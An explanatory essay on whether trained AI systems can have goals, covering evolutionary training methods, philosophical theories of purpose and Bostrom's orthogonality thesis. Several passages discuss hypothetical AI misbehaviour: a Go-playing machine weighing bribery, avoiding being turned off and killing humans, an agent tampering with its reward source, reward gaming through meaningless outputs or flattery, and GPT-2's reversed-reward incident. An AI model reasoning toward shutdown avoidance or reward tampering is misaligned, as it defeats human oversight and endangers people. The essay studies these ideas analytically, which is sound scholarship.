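In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020), Whitelam, Selin and colleagues proved that a very simple form of evolution is equivalent, on average, to gradient descent. They add small random numbers to all the parameters of one network. If the loss doesn't rise, they keep the change. If it rises by ΔL, they keep the change with probability e^(−βΔL), where β sets how strict the test is. As the mutations become smaller, the network's average path over many runs approaches gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ² is the variance of the mutations.

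The one-parameter example shows why the mutations have to be small. Let β be 1, and let each mutation be +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. At θ = 3 the procedure always keeps a change of −0.1. A change of +0.1 raises the loss by 0.61, so the procedure keeps it with probability e^(−0.61), or 0.54. The average move is about −0.023, while the formula gives −0.03. With mutations a tenth as large, the average move is −0.000292 and the formula gives −0.0003, a difference of less than 3 per cent.

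The proof covers a single network that changes by trial and error. Whitelam and colleagues stress that it needs no population, and they don't claim that it extends to more complicated schemes in which many networks interact or mutations alter a network's structure. The result connects gradient descent to blind mutation, but not to competition among variants. Because it holds in the limit of tiny mutations, it also doesn't guarantee that the blind method would finish in a reasonable time.

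*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for evolution strategies. The gradient estimate approaches the true gradient as the number of parameters, d, grows, provided that the noise added to each parameter shrinks faster than 1/√d. Otherwise the total change to the parameters gets too large for a local slope to describe.

A more general link comes from the biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*. If selection is the only thing acting on some trait, and one scales average fitness to 1, the trait's average changes in each generation by

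covariance of fitness and trait = (slope of fitness on trait) × (variance of the trait)

Gradient descent also multiplies a slope by the learning rate. The variation in a population therefore plays the same role as the learning rate, and selection cannot change a population with no variation. If the population is clustered tightly around its average, one can treat it as a single point moving uphill. Frank fits Newton's method and Bayesian updating into the same scheme, which he describes as a mathematical structure and not an empirical hypothesis. Fitting gradient descent and natural selection into this scheme does not show that they are the same process.

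*Evolvability* (2009), by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, models evolution as a restricted kind of learning. In the model, an organism is a rule for responding to conditions, and its fitness is how often its response is the best one. In each generation, selection can compare a limited number of mutants by their overall performance, and evolution succeeds if it gets close to the ideal rule within a reasonable number of generations. Any rule that can evolve this way can also be learned, but some learnable rules cannot evolve. One example is the rule for telling whether an odd or even number of certain switches is on. A learner can work out the right switches from individual examples, but selection uses only overall performance, and a nearly correct guess performs no better than a hopeless one. Gradient descent uses more information than overall performance, since it traces each error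 back to the parameters that contributed to it.

Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued in 2016 that evolution can nevertheless learn from experience. In a popular account, *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?*, Watson uses the example of an animal's legs. If a mutation can lengthen only the front or the back pair, becoming taller takes several mutations, and animals with only some of them may be worse off. If past selection has linked the pairs, one mutation lengthens all four legs. Watson's computer models suggest that selection adjusts the connections between genes much as training adjusts those in a neural network. This gives some reason to think that evolution is more capable than people assume, but gradient descent still involves no population.

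### Evolutionary methods in 2025 and 2026

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies selection to computer programs. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the system keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model rewrites parts of some of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores each new one. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) says that only correct programs with top scores go back into the database, and that the system also preserves some diversity, for example in code length. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) reports that people have used AlphaEvolve to schedule work in data centres and to design circuits. A similar open-source system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five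 of nine benchmarks.

AlphaEvolve meets Lewontin's three conditions for evolution far better than gradient descent does. Its programs differ, the differences affect which programs get copied, and the copies resemble their parents. The language model makes educated guesses based on the large amount of code it has learned from, so the variation isn't blind, but Lewontin's conditions don't require it to be. Yet hardly anyone would say that a program for scheduling a data centre has drives. People decide what the program is for, which can be hard work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding hidden constraints and adjusting how programs were scored until AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions.

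Researchers have also begun to tune language models with evolution strategies, which many had thought impossible with billions of parameters. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used only 30 noisy copies of the model for each update. They tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The evolution strategy raised the accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters from 10.0 to 60.5 per cent, while the best GRPO run reached 32.5 per cent. Across seven models, accuracy rose by an average of 36.4 percentage points with the evolution strategy and 21.4 with GRPO.

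Other researchers have not found so large an advantage. Abdi and colleagues, in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), found that the two methods scored within three or four points of each other, with GRPO slightly ahead. They suggest that differences in software or settings may explain the disagreement. Their evolution strategy also did much more damage than GRPO to what small models already knew.

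It is still surprising that 30 copies were enough, since such a small sample should be very noisy. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites evidence that the loss curves strongly in only a few directions during fine-tuning, so errors in the other directions have little effect on the task being trained. Those errors may still hurt performance on other tasks, which would fit the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues observed.

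Training a language model from scratch seems to need far more copies. Sarkar and colleagues used 1,048,576 at once. To make this practical, they built each table of noise by multiplying two thin strips of random numbers, so a table of 1,000 by 1,000 needs as few as 2,000 random numbers instead of a million. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* calculates that this shortcut adds a negligible amount, about 4,000, to a variance factor of a million. Sarkar and colleagues' small network reached 3.40 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error, against 3.58 for a network of a different design trained by backpropagation. Ordinary language models do much better than either, so the experiment shows only that the method can work from scratch.

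One reason to accept this drawback is that an evolution strategy can use any score, even one with no gradient. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses such a strategy to make a model's statements about its own knowledge match its answers better. The score depends on how two separate replies relate, which is awkward for ordinary gradient methods.

In all these cases, somebody chose the score. A team led by Aaron Walsman at Harvard's Kempner Institute evolved agents without one (John 2026, *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*). They put simple agents, each with a small neural network, into worlds made of square cells. One world had 1,024 × 1,024 cells and 10,000 agents. An agent has to find food and water to survive and reproduce, and its offspring inherit its network with random mutations. Agents receive no reward and do not learn during their lives.

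Where food was far from water, agents with better sensors, such as an internal compass, reliably evolved to make long journeys between the two. Sensors also affected whether agents evolved to attack each other for the contents of a cell. In small worlds, useful behaviour sometimes appeared and then vanished by chance, while large populations were more stable. The researchers chose the terrain, the sensors and the possible actions, but they did not design the agents' behaviour.

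### What the measure has to do with goals

The methods differ in how far they resemble natural selection, and also in what decides success.

| Method | Do variants compete? | Is the variation blind? | What decides success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Yes | Yes | Reproduction |
| Gradient descent on text | No | No | Accuracy of prediction |
| GRPO | Yes, as answers | Partly | A reward that developers choose |
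| Evolution strategies | Only through their scores | Yes | Any score that developers choose |
| AlphaEvolve | Yes, as programs | Partly | An evaluator that the user supplies |
| Kempner grid worlds | Yes | Yes | Reproduction |

The last column matters most for goals. Foraging and fighting appeared in the grid worlds, where success meant leaving offspring, but not among AlphaEvolve's programs, which also come from a competing population. The comparison is rough, because a scheduling program can't eat or fight. But we can imagine changing the measure of success without changing the training method. If engineers could calculate the slope of a loss that fell whenever a program made more copies of itself, gradient descent on that loss would tend to produce a program that copied itself, even though it had never competed with other programs. Conversely, Sarkar and colleagues bred networks to predict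 text, so a tendency to self-copying could spread in their experiment only if it happened to go with better predictions.

The search method still affects the result. Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model for short answers, whether or not they were correct. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. The evolution strategy didn't do this, even though it had no such penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that it favours settings whose neighbours also score well, so a trick that works only at one precise setting earns little. They tested only one model, but the result shows that two methods can satisfy the same measure with different behaviour. The measure limits what training can favour but doesn't fully determine how the model behaves, which leaves room for goals that nobody intended.

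Selection in an evolution strategy is narrower than natural selection, even though a high score gives a network more influence on the next generation. In nature, anything that leads to more descendants is favored, including speed, camouflage, theft and helping a sister. In training, the experimenter does the copying, and a network can ordinarily affect the outcome only through its score. A farmer who saves ten seeds from each of the sweetest melons and throws away the rest is selecting in a similar way. A plant gains nothing by putting its energy into making more seeds, and it leaves no descendants if its fruit is no longer among the sweetest as a result.

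A language model trained to predict text is like the melon. Its developers select it for how well it predicts, not for copying itself, staying in operation or defeating other models, except where one of these happens to improve its score. Competition among models already in use might reward these things, but that would be a separate process from training.

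## Can a system that did not evolve have goals of its own?

Nobody thinks a melon wants to be sweet, even if a farmer bred it for sweetness. A chess program trained to win is a harder case. Some theorists hold that it has no goal of winning, because only living things have goals. Others think goals come from a certain kind of history, but disagree about whether training is that kind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the answer depended on whether talk of goals helps people predict what the program will do.

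### Staying alive as the source of goals

Heylighen starts from *autopoiesis*, a living system's continuous production of its own parts, which it needs to stay in existence. A cell builds proteins and fats from what it takes in, and some of these form the membrane that controls what comes in. If this cycle stops, the cell dies, so some conditions are good for the cell and others are bad. Heylighen thinks all value begins with this difference. Even a bacterium acts on it, by changing direction when it senses that food is getting scarcer. Natural selection later added more elaborate ways of telling good from bad, and humans can picture several possible futures and choose one as a goal.

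A language model doesn't make its own parts, and a data centre's staff and equipment supply its power. If the power failed, Heylighen writes, the model would stop and do nothing to restore it. It produces answers for people and takes its goals from them. It may set itself smaller goals, such as finding a source, but only because a user wanted an essay. Heylighen concludes that such a system has "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values".

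In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that an organism's primary goal is to go on existing, which nobody assigned to it, whereas an algorithm always acts on behalf of someone else, however indirectly its makers specified the task. More parameters or data wouldn't change this, because agency in his sense depends on how a system is organised, not on its size. He accepts that programs can imitate self-production but doubts that an imitation could ever capture everything an organism does. If anyone creates general intelligence, he expects it to come from a biological laboratory. That prediction depends partly on his definition of general intelligence, which, unlike Legg and Hutter's, includes setting one's own goals.

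Putting the program in a robot doesn't settle whether the system has goals of its own either. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) discuss a robot with two extra inputs that are supposed to represent hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but an experimenter supplied and named them. Froese and Ziemke think it is at best a metaphor to say that the robot wants to drink, or that a thermostat is concerned about the temperature.

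In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo describes a robot that would have goals of its own. Its skills would fade unless it used them, but using them could make it overheat, so it would have to manage its temperature and energy while maintaining the skills it needs to do so. Di Paolo thinks such a robot would care about what it did, and might ask whether a job could wait until tomorrow. He used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it would probably refuse to go to Mars. The essay contrasts this robot with language models and the agentic systems that carry out plans in several steps, whose output has no effect on whether they stay intact.

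Di Paolo's robot would not need an evolutionary past to have goals. Heylighen gives natural selection a large role, but something without ancestors can still need to maintain itself. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) even argues that evolution cannot explain agency, because evolution requires things that already survive and replicate. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) instead ties goals to reproduction. On that view, artificial agents that evolve to serve people have only borrowed goals, whereas agents that evolved to reproduce quickly would have their own. It also predicts that those goals would probably conflict with ours and that the agents would occasionally multiply into a plague.

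### Needing something and wanting it

The weak point in the life-based view is the step from what a system needs to what it aims at. A candle flame goes out without oxygen, but it doesn't want oxygen. Heylighen replies that an outside force keeps a flame going, while an organism has an internal drive and acts to correct whatever disturbs it. But a thermostat also corrects disturbances, although its existence doesn't depend on whether the room is warm or cold.

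So the view must be that a system has goals when it corrects disturbances and its own existence depends on doing so. *Living systems*, a critique of this tradition, argues that the way organisms interact with their surroundings doesn't justify describing them in terms of purposes. A reader can accept everything biologists say about how a cell maintains itself without concluding that the cell is trying to maintain itself.

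A system that depends on the result does seem to have a stake in what happens, but it isn't obvious that a goal requires a stake. A woman who leaves money for a library in her will has a goal, although she won't live to see the library and her survival doesn't depend on it. Perhaps she could form that goal only because she was a living creature with needs. Goals may have first arisen that way, but that doesn't show that they can't arise in any other way.

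Some animals also act against their own survival. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by inclusive fitness, since the animal's relatives benefit. He is probably right, but then the explanation for the sting is natural selection among the bee's ancestors rather than the bee's need to maintain itself.

### Purposes that come from a history

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. According to the most common account in the philosophy of biology, this is because hearts exist today because past hearts pumped blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that many philosophers find this account attractive because it implies that a damaged heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, so one can say that it is failing at something. The standard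 it fails to meet comes from the history of hearts, so nobody had to set it.

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske used the same idea to explain how a state of the brain can be about something. In one of Millikan's examples, a beaver slaps the water with its tail and other beavers dive. The slap means danger because responding to it helped beavers in the past when there was danger. On Dretske's theory, a state represents whatever it acquired the function of indicating. These general theories of content also apply to goals, because a desire for water has to be about water.

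Donald Davidson imagined the best-known test of such theories in 1987. Lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. This *Swampman* walks home, greets Davidson's friends and writes philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman couldn't recognise the friends, since he had never met them, or mean anything by his words, since he had never learned them.

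Even more oddly, Millikan's theory implies that Swampman's heart doesn't have the function of pumping blood and that he has no beliefs or desires, since nothing about him is there because of what it did in the past. On this theory, he isn't looking for food when he opens the fridge. Dretske's theory implies the same, except that Swampman could presumably acquire some functions by learning. On the life-based view, he probably has goals from the start, because he breathes, digests and replaces his own cells.

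Many philosophers think that a theory must be wrong if it denies Swampman a mind. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* expresses their intuition by adapting Shylock's line: "If you tickle him, does he not laugh?" If you learned that an old friend had formed by chance in a swamp last Tuesday, you would probably still believe that he had wanted his lunch on Wednesday.

Defenders of these theories can reply that everyday judgement doesn't settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that being able to recognise water doesn't make someone an expert on what water is. A liquid that only looked and tasted like water wouldn't be water. Another common reply is that Swampman will never exist, but the first animal to gain a useful new ability through mutation also has no history of selection for it.

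The comparison with water has a weakness. Water's hidden structure explains its behavior, such as when it boils and what it dissolves, but Swampman's lack of a history explains nothing about what he will do next, because he will do whatever Davidson would have done in the same circumstances.

### Is training the right kind of history?

Unlike Swampman, a trained network has a history in which some features lasted because of their effects. Philosophers who tie content to selection don't require natural selection, and Dretske relied on learning. But in 1993 he argued that artificial things could not be intelligent, because they are not products of learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed networks that learn.

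Dretske holds that a bird's pecking at red pellets is an action if some state of its visual system correlates with the presence of red pellets, the bird has learned to peck when it is in that state, and it learned to do so partly because of that correlation. Dennett objected that it isn't clear why the bird must learn the connection, since evolution or a designer could set it up instead. Without the learning requirement, though, a thermostat would count as an agent.

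Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are still too easy to meet. AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, learned to answer "panda" when it was in a state that correlated with pictures of pandas. It meets all the conditions, yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Its answer has no effect on which photograph comes next, so it never had to learn to do one thing in order to make another possible. Butlin proposes that a system has goals only if its learning is sensitive to how its outputs affect the situations it faces next.

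DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, meets this condition. It keeps an estimate, Q, of how much reward will eventually follow from each action in each situation. After each action it moves the estimate up or down according to the error

R + γQ(next) − Q(now)

where R is the reward it has just received, Q(now) is the old estimate for the action, Q(next) is the estimate for the best action available afterwards, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a player can take 1 point now and finish, or open a door and take 10 points behind it. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and for simplicity each update corrects the whole error. The first time the player takes the 10 points, the estimate for doing so rises to 10. The next time it opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for opening the door rises to 9. That beats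 the 1 point, and from then on the player opens the door even though this earns nothing by itself.

By this test, a language model that has only learned to predict text isn't an agent, because its guess at the next word in training doesn't affect what text it sees afterwards. Assistants get further training by reward, and whether this makes them agents depends on what counts as an output. If an entire answer is one output, training resembles learning which of several slot machines pays best. Butlin excludes this kind of learning because pulling one lever doesn't change the situation the player faces next. If each word is an output, it changes the input for the next word, and the model can learn to write one thing because of what it leads to. The case for agency is clearer when developers reward a model for finishing a task with tools. If the model runs code and gets an error message, it has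 to deal with that message next.

Butlin also considers a program that engineers train to imitate a reinforcement learner by showing it the right action for every situation. The two programs would play identically, but on his account only the original has a goal, because the imitator's training did not depend on the results of its actions. He accepts this, and also that Swampman would not be an agent at first. In both cases, the history makes no difference to what the system will do next.

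Even if training can confer purposes, people may disagree about which ones. Dretske saw this problem in certain ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them down towards mud with no oxygen, where they thrive, but someone with a bar magnet can lure them up to their deaths. The history of selection fits two accounts of what the magnets are for. The lured bacteria have made a mistake if the magnets are for finding places without oxygen, but not if the magnets are for following a magnetic field.

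*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) considers several possible sources of an AI system's purpose, including its designers' intentions and whatever promotes its own survival. Suppose developers want a truthful assistant, but the people who rate its answers tend to prefer flattery. An assistant that flatters is malfunctioning if its function is what the developers intended, but working properly if its function is to do whatever earned reward.

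### Agents that keep working

Heylighen also points out that a language model is active only while processing an input and that its parameters don't change after training. If someone deletes a conversation, no trace of it remains in the model, so it is hard to see what could hold a lasting aim. This description fits a chatbot that answers a question and stops.

By 2026, however, developers were also running language models as agents that work for hours. A simple program calls the model again and again. Each time, the model receives the task, a record of what it has done and the results of any tools it has used, and chooses the next step. An agent can also save notes to a file and read them later. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to keep the shop's website running and check it every ten minutes. At three in the morning, while the owner is asleep, the site goes down. The agent finds that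 a disk is full, moves some old files and restarts the site.

As Heylighen says, nothing happens in the model between calls. But the aim is still in the notes, and the system made up of the model, the notes and the program that calls the model keeps returning to it. Similarly, we wouldn't say that a person has given up on writing her book because she is in a dreamless sleep. Butlin counts a system as an agent even after its parameters stop changing, because what it learned earlier still explains what it does.

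The owner chose the aim, which fits Heylighen's account. But some of what an agent does goes against its instructions. Heylighen mentions that developers train models to refuse certain requests. A model that won't explain how to build a bomb is acting on a preference that didn't come from the user's prompt and that it also has in other conversations.

This preference isn't borrowed merely because developers put it there, since people don't choose to be born with hunger either. The remaining difference is again one of stakes, because hunger helps keep a person alive, while refusing to explain bombs does nothing to keep the model running.

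### Goals as a way of predicting

Dennett's approach does not depend on whether a system is alive or on its history. One could in principle predict a chess program's next move from the physics of its chips or from its code, but it is far easier to assume that the program wants to win and will find a good way to do it. Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the *intentional stance*. He held that if we can reliably predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires, then it has them in the only sense that matters.

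Critics object that this makes goals too easy to have, because one can also say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) discusses criteria that a thermostat might meet: it has a boundary, its actions originate within it, it has a goal, and it adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. Whether it meets them depends partly on where an observer draws the boundary. Dennett was willing to count thermostats as having goals. But for a system this simple, saying that it wants something adds little, because "it switches on below 20 degrees" predicts its behavior just as well.

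*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a stricter test that machines could also pass. An agent must be able to model the outcomes of different actions. A thermostat fails this test, but a chess program that compares possible moves seems to pass. Butlin (2023) similarly argues that a reinforcement learner that uses a model of its environment to look ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons.

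Anyone who mainly wants to know what a system will do can use a weaker standard for having a goal. The system only has to reach much the same outcome from many starting points and find another way when something blocks it. A ball pushed off course doesn't come back, but the agent looking after the website tries something else if a restart fails. Engineers can test for this by putting obstacles in the way. The test works equally well on a reinforcement learner and on its imitator, though on Butlin's account only one of them has a goal.

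The argument about life may still matter for how people ought to treat machines. If a thing can be better or worse off only when it has a stake in its own existence, a language model can't suffer from an unpleasant conversation, as Heylighen concludes. The absence of inherent values isn't enough to support his reassurance that AI systems won't want to overpower people, and he has separate arguments about the limits of single-minded planning and the values that models absorb from human writing. Froese and Ziemke cite the philosopher Hans Jonas's example of a torpedo that homes in on its target. Jonas asked whether the torpedo had the kind of identity that could make it "the bearer of purpose", and it may not, but it would still follow a ship that changed course.

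## Can any level of intelligence be combined with any final goal?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a mind of any ability could, in principle, have almost any final goal. A mind might understand physics, politics and poetry better than any human and want only to count grains of sand. Ability and goal can also be separated in a simple machine. If engineers reversed one connection in a homing torpedo, it would steer away from ships as accurately as it had steered towards them.

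Bostrom (2012) described the thesis geometrically in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes are at right angles, so moving along one doesn't change your position on the other. On a graph of intelligence against final goals, nearly every point would represent an agent that could exist in principle.

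Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This definition, like Legg and Hutter's, doesn't specify a goal, but the thesis still needs an argument. A definition of running speed doesn't mention body weight, yet nobody who weighs 300 kilograms runs a fast mile. Facts about how minds work might similarly limit which goals an intelligent mind can have.

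Bostrom thinks people find the thesis hard to accept because human minds are the only highly intelligent ones they know. He compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different, though you might not be able to tell whose brain was whose side by side. He also borrows the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazines, which sometimes showed a giant insect-like alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, on the assumption that any creature would find her attractive. An alien that had evolved would probably at least care about food, injury and its offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

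### Goals that some minds cannot hold

The words "more or less" in the thesis allow for exceptions. A very simple machine, such as a thermostat, can't have a complicated goal, such as making a tax system fair, because it would need enough memory to hold the goal and some way to use it in making decisions. A brilliant mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, wouldn't stay brilliant for long.

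The philosopher Stuart Armstrong made the exceptions more precise in *General Purpose Intelligence* in 2013. He writes that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, including indirect ones such as wanting to impress people who would like the agent to be less capable. He also excludes goals too complex for the agent to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down, or one that the agent would need twenty years to look up each time.

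An agent can have a goal that is impossible to achieve. It could try to disprove a basic rule of logic, for example, and Armstrong points out that mathematicians have occasionally tried to show that classical logic is inconsistent. Goals that rest on a mistake are harder to account for. If someone built a machine to keep the ghosts in a house comfortable, it might become intelligent enough to learn that there are no ghosts. It might then stop or keep heating the house, but it is hard to say which would count as keeping its original goal. The goal of making paperclips doesn't raise this problem because it doesn't depend on a false belief.

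With these exclusions, Armstrong argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He only needs to argue about high intelligence, since one can always make an intelligent agent less intelligent. He doesn't try to show that an agent would keep the same goal as it became more intelligent.

### Reason and desire

In the eighteenth century David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. The belief that it is raining makes you fetch an umbrella only if you want to stay dry, and a child who wants to splash in puddles may run outside without one. If Hume was right about every possible mind, a machine could learn everything there is to know without acquiring a new final goal.

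Bostrom welcomes this support but doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves, its other desires might override them. An agent might also be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Or it might be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs or desires, yet still steers events towards some outcome.

Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality, because some philosophers expect more of a rational agent than skilful planning. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain as most people do, except when it will happen on a future Tuesday. Offered a choice between agony next Tuesday and a slight headache on Wednesday, he picks the agony, though he'll mind it very much when Tuesday comes. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner. For example, he could be good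 at finding a surgeon who is free on Tuesday and charges less to operate without an anaesthetic.

### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong begins with scientists, whose morals have varied enormously. His examples include Darwin, who was humane, and Shirō Ishii, who directed Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners. Armstrong treats this variation only as a hint, and it is weak evidence about minds that did not evolve, because both men were born with roughly the same human drives.

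He then considers agents with unlimited computing power. The best known is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. As in Legg and Hutter's coin game, the reward can be given for anything measurable, so AIXI can be defined with the goal of curing diseases or of making paperclips.

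Strictly speaking, though, the second AIXI's goal is to get the reward, not to make paperclips. If it could tamper with the source of the reward, it might stop pursuing paperclips. Armstrong's other ideal agent seems to avoid this problem. He imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that can calculate what will happen and advises an obedient agent inside the universe. The supercomputer judges future states of the world directly, so it doesn't need rewards.

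No such computer could exist, and AIXI's calculations would never finish. Armstrong therefore asks what would happen if an ideal agent tried to design a real-world machine to pursue the agent's goal. With unlimited intelligence, it would find the most effective design. It doesn't matter that the designer is impossible, because the machine it designed could exist.

Someone who doubts the thesis can reply that the most effective design possible might still not be very good. If high intelligence really does exclude some goal, the ideal designer would have to settle for a stupid machine, or for a clever one that wanted something else and made paperclips along the way. Armstrong answers by listing what a person who denies the thesis has to believe. There must be some goal, G, for which all of these are true:

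1. No efficient agent with goal G can exist in the real world.
2. A being with unlimited intelligence and resources that shared the goal would fail to design one.
3. A human society would also fail, even if it badly wanted to succeed and had a million years.
4. A rich human society that was highly motivated to achieve G could not do so.
5. No alien society could design such an agent or achieve G either.
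6. No pattern of rewards could train an intelligent agent to follow G.
7. No environment could cause such an agent to evolve.

Armstrong says that the later claims all follow from the first, so they aren't additional evidence against anyone who already accepts it. They do make the first claim harder to accept. The fourth is probably the least believable. A dictator could surely produce a great many paperclips by devoting a whole country to making them, with mines, steelworks and a ministry to run them.

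This country has paperclips as a goal by Armstrong's standard, the weaker one from the last section, because it reliably reaches the same outcome. But arguably nobody there wants paperclips for their own sake, because the miners want their wages and the ministers want to stay out of prison. A goal that people pursue only out of fear may not outlast the dictator, so the example gives less support to the claim that an intelligent agent could have paperclips as a final goal.

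### Reversing the score

The thesis is almost trivially true for some designs. Economists often describe a rational agent as having a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a score, and choosing the action with the highest expected score. If programmers write an agent this way, they can replace the function without changing anything else.

Take a program that controls a dam. A storm is coming and the reservoir is nearly full. The program considers three plans and predicts these results:

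| Plan | Houses flooded | Electricity generated (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Release water slowly, starting now | 0 | 300 |
| Hold the water until tomorrow, then release it | 40 | 500 |
| Do nothing until the dam overflows | 900 | 100 |

If the score is minus the number of houses flooded, the plans score 0, −40 and −900, and the program chooses the first. If someone deletes the minus sign, the scores become 0, 40 and 900, and it chooses the third. If the score is the amount of electricity, it chooses the second. The program uses the same information about rainfall and rivers and makes the same predictions in all three cases.

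*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) quotes a short version of this argument by Yudkowsky. How many paperclips each possible action would lead to is a purely factual question. If a system can answer it, then connecting its answers to something that can act produces an agent that seeks paperclips.

Reliably doing badly also takes ability. Someone who gets every question wrong on a twenty-question true-or-false test almost certainly knows the answers, since guessing would produce that result only about once in a million attempts. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same point about Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. If rewards run from 0 to 1, replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns an agent that minimises reward into one that maximises it, so getting the lowest possible score is as hard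 as getting the highest.

The change looks easy in the dam program because its goal is in one line of code, separate from its knowledge. Armstrong acknowledges that neural networks and humans aren't built like this. For them he relies on other arguments, such as one based on the great range of things people have wanted. He thinks that if humans can build human-level AI at all, they could give it any goal that any person has ever had.

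Reversing a score once changed what a neural network learned. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI described an accident that occurred while they were training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people would rate highly. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. The bug preserved the pressure to write natural English, so the model did not produce gibberish. The researchers had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. They were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

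The accident shows that the same method can push a model in opposite directions, even by mistake, without destroying its fluency. It is much weaker evidence about highly intelligent minds. GPT-2 was a weak model by later standards, and it is doubtful that it had a goal at all. Its output was also the opposite of what the raters wanted, so it still depended on human preferences, whereas a goal like counting sand would not.

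### Two meanings of intelligence

Bostrom's thesis matters to many people because it is used to argue that AI could end human existence. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) say this argument has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

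They object that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, the ability to think well about everything humans think about, including ethics and which goals are worth having. But the second premise is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one already has. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

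Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at Go. It might realise that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. People who worry about AI readily accept that it could have these thoughts. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never realise that killing everyone is bad or that it is better to keep a promise. The line between the thoughts it can and cannot have seems arbitrary to them.

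In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that considering a thought isn't the same as accepting it. A clever machine can consider whether the Moon is green cheese, but its intelligence keeps it from believing so. He argues that "bad" to the Go-playing machine means "leading to fewer wins", so killing everyone isn't bad in that sense if the number of wins stays the same. If "bad" means "causing suffering", the machine can agree that killing everyone is bad and carry on, because it isn't trying to avoid suffering.

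Häggström gives a similar answer about reflecting on goals. Suppose a machine that makes paperclips considers whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. Häggström allows exceptions, such as when a more powerful machine threatens to smash it unless it switches and promises it 10^17 paperclips if it does.

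Häggström seems right that the risk argument needs only one kind of intelligence. To outmanoeuvre people, a machine would have to predict how they would react to a broken promise. It would need to understand their ethics to do this but, much like a confidence trickster, would not need to share them.

His account of reflection is less convincing. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never really been just to make paperclips. That answer means no change of mind could count against the thesis, and Häggström concedes there is "a bit of circularity" in it.

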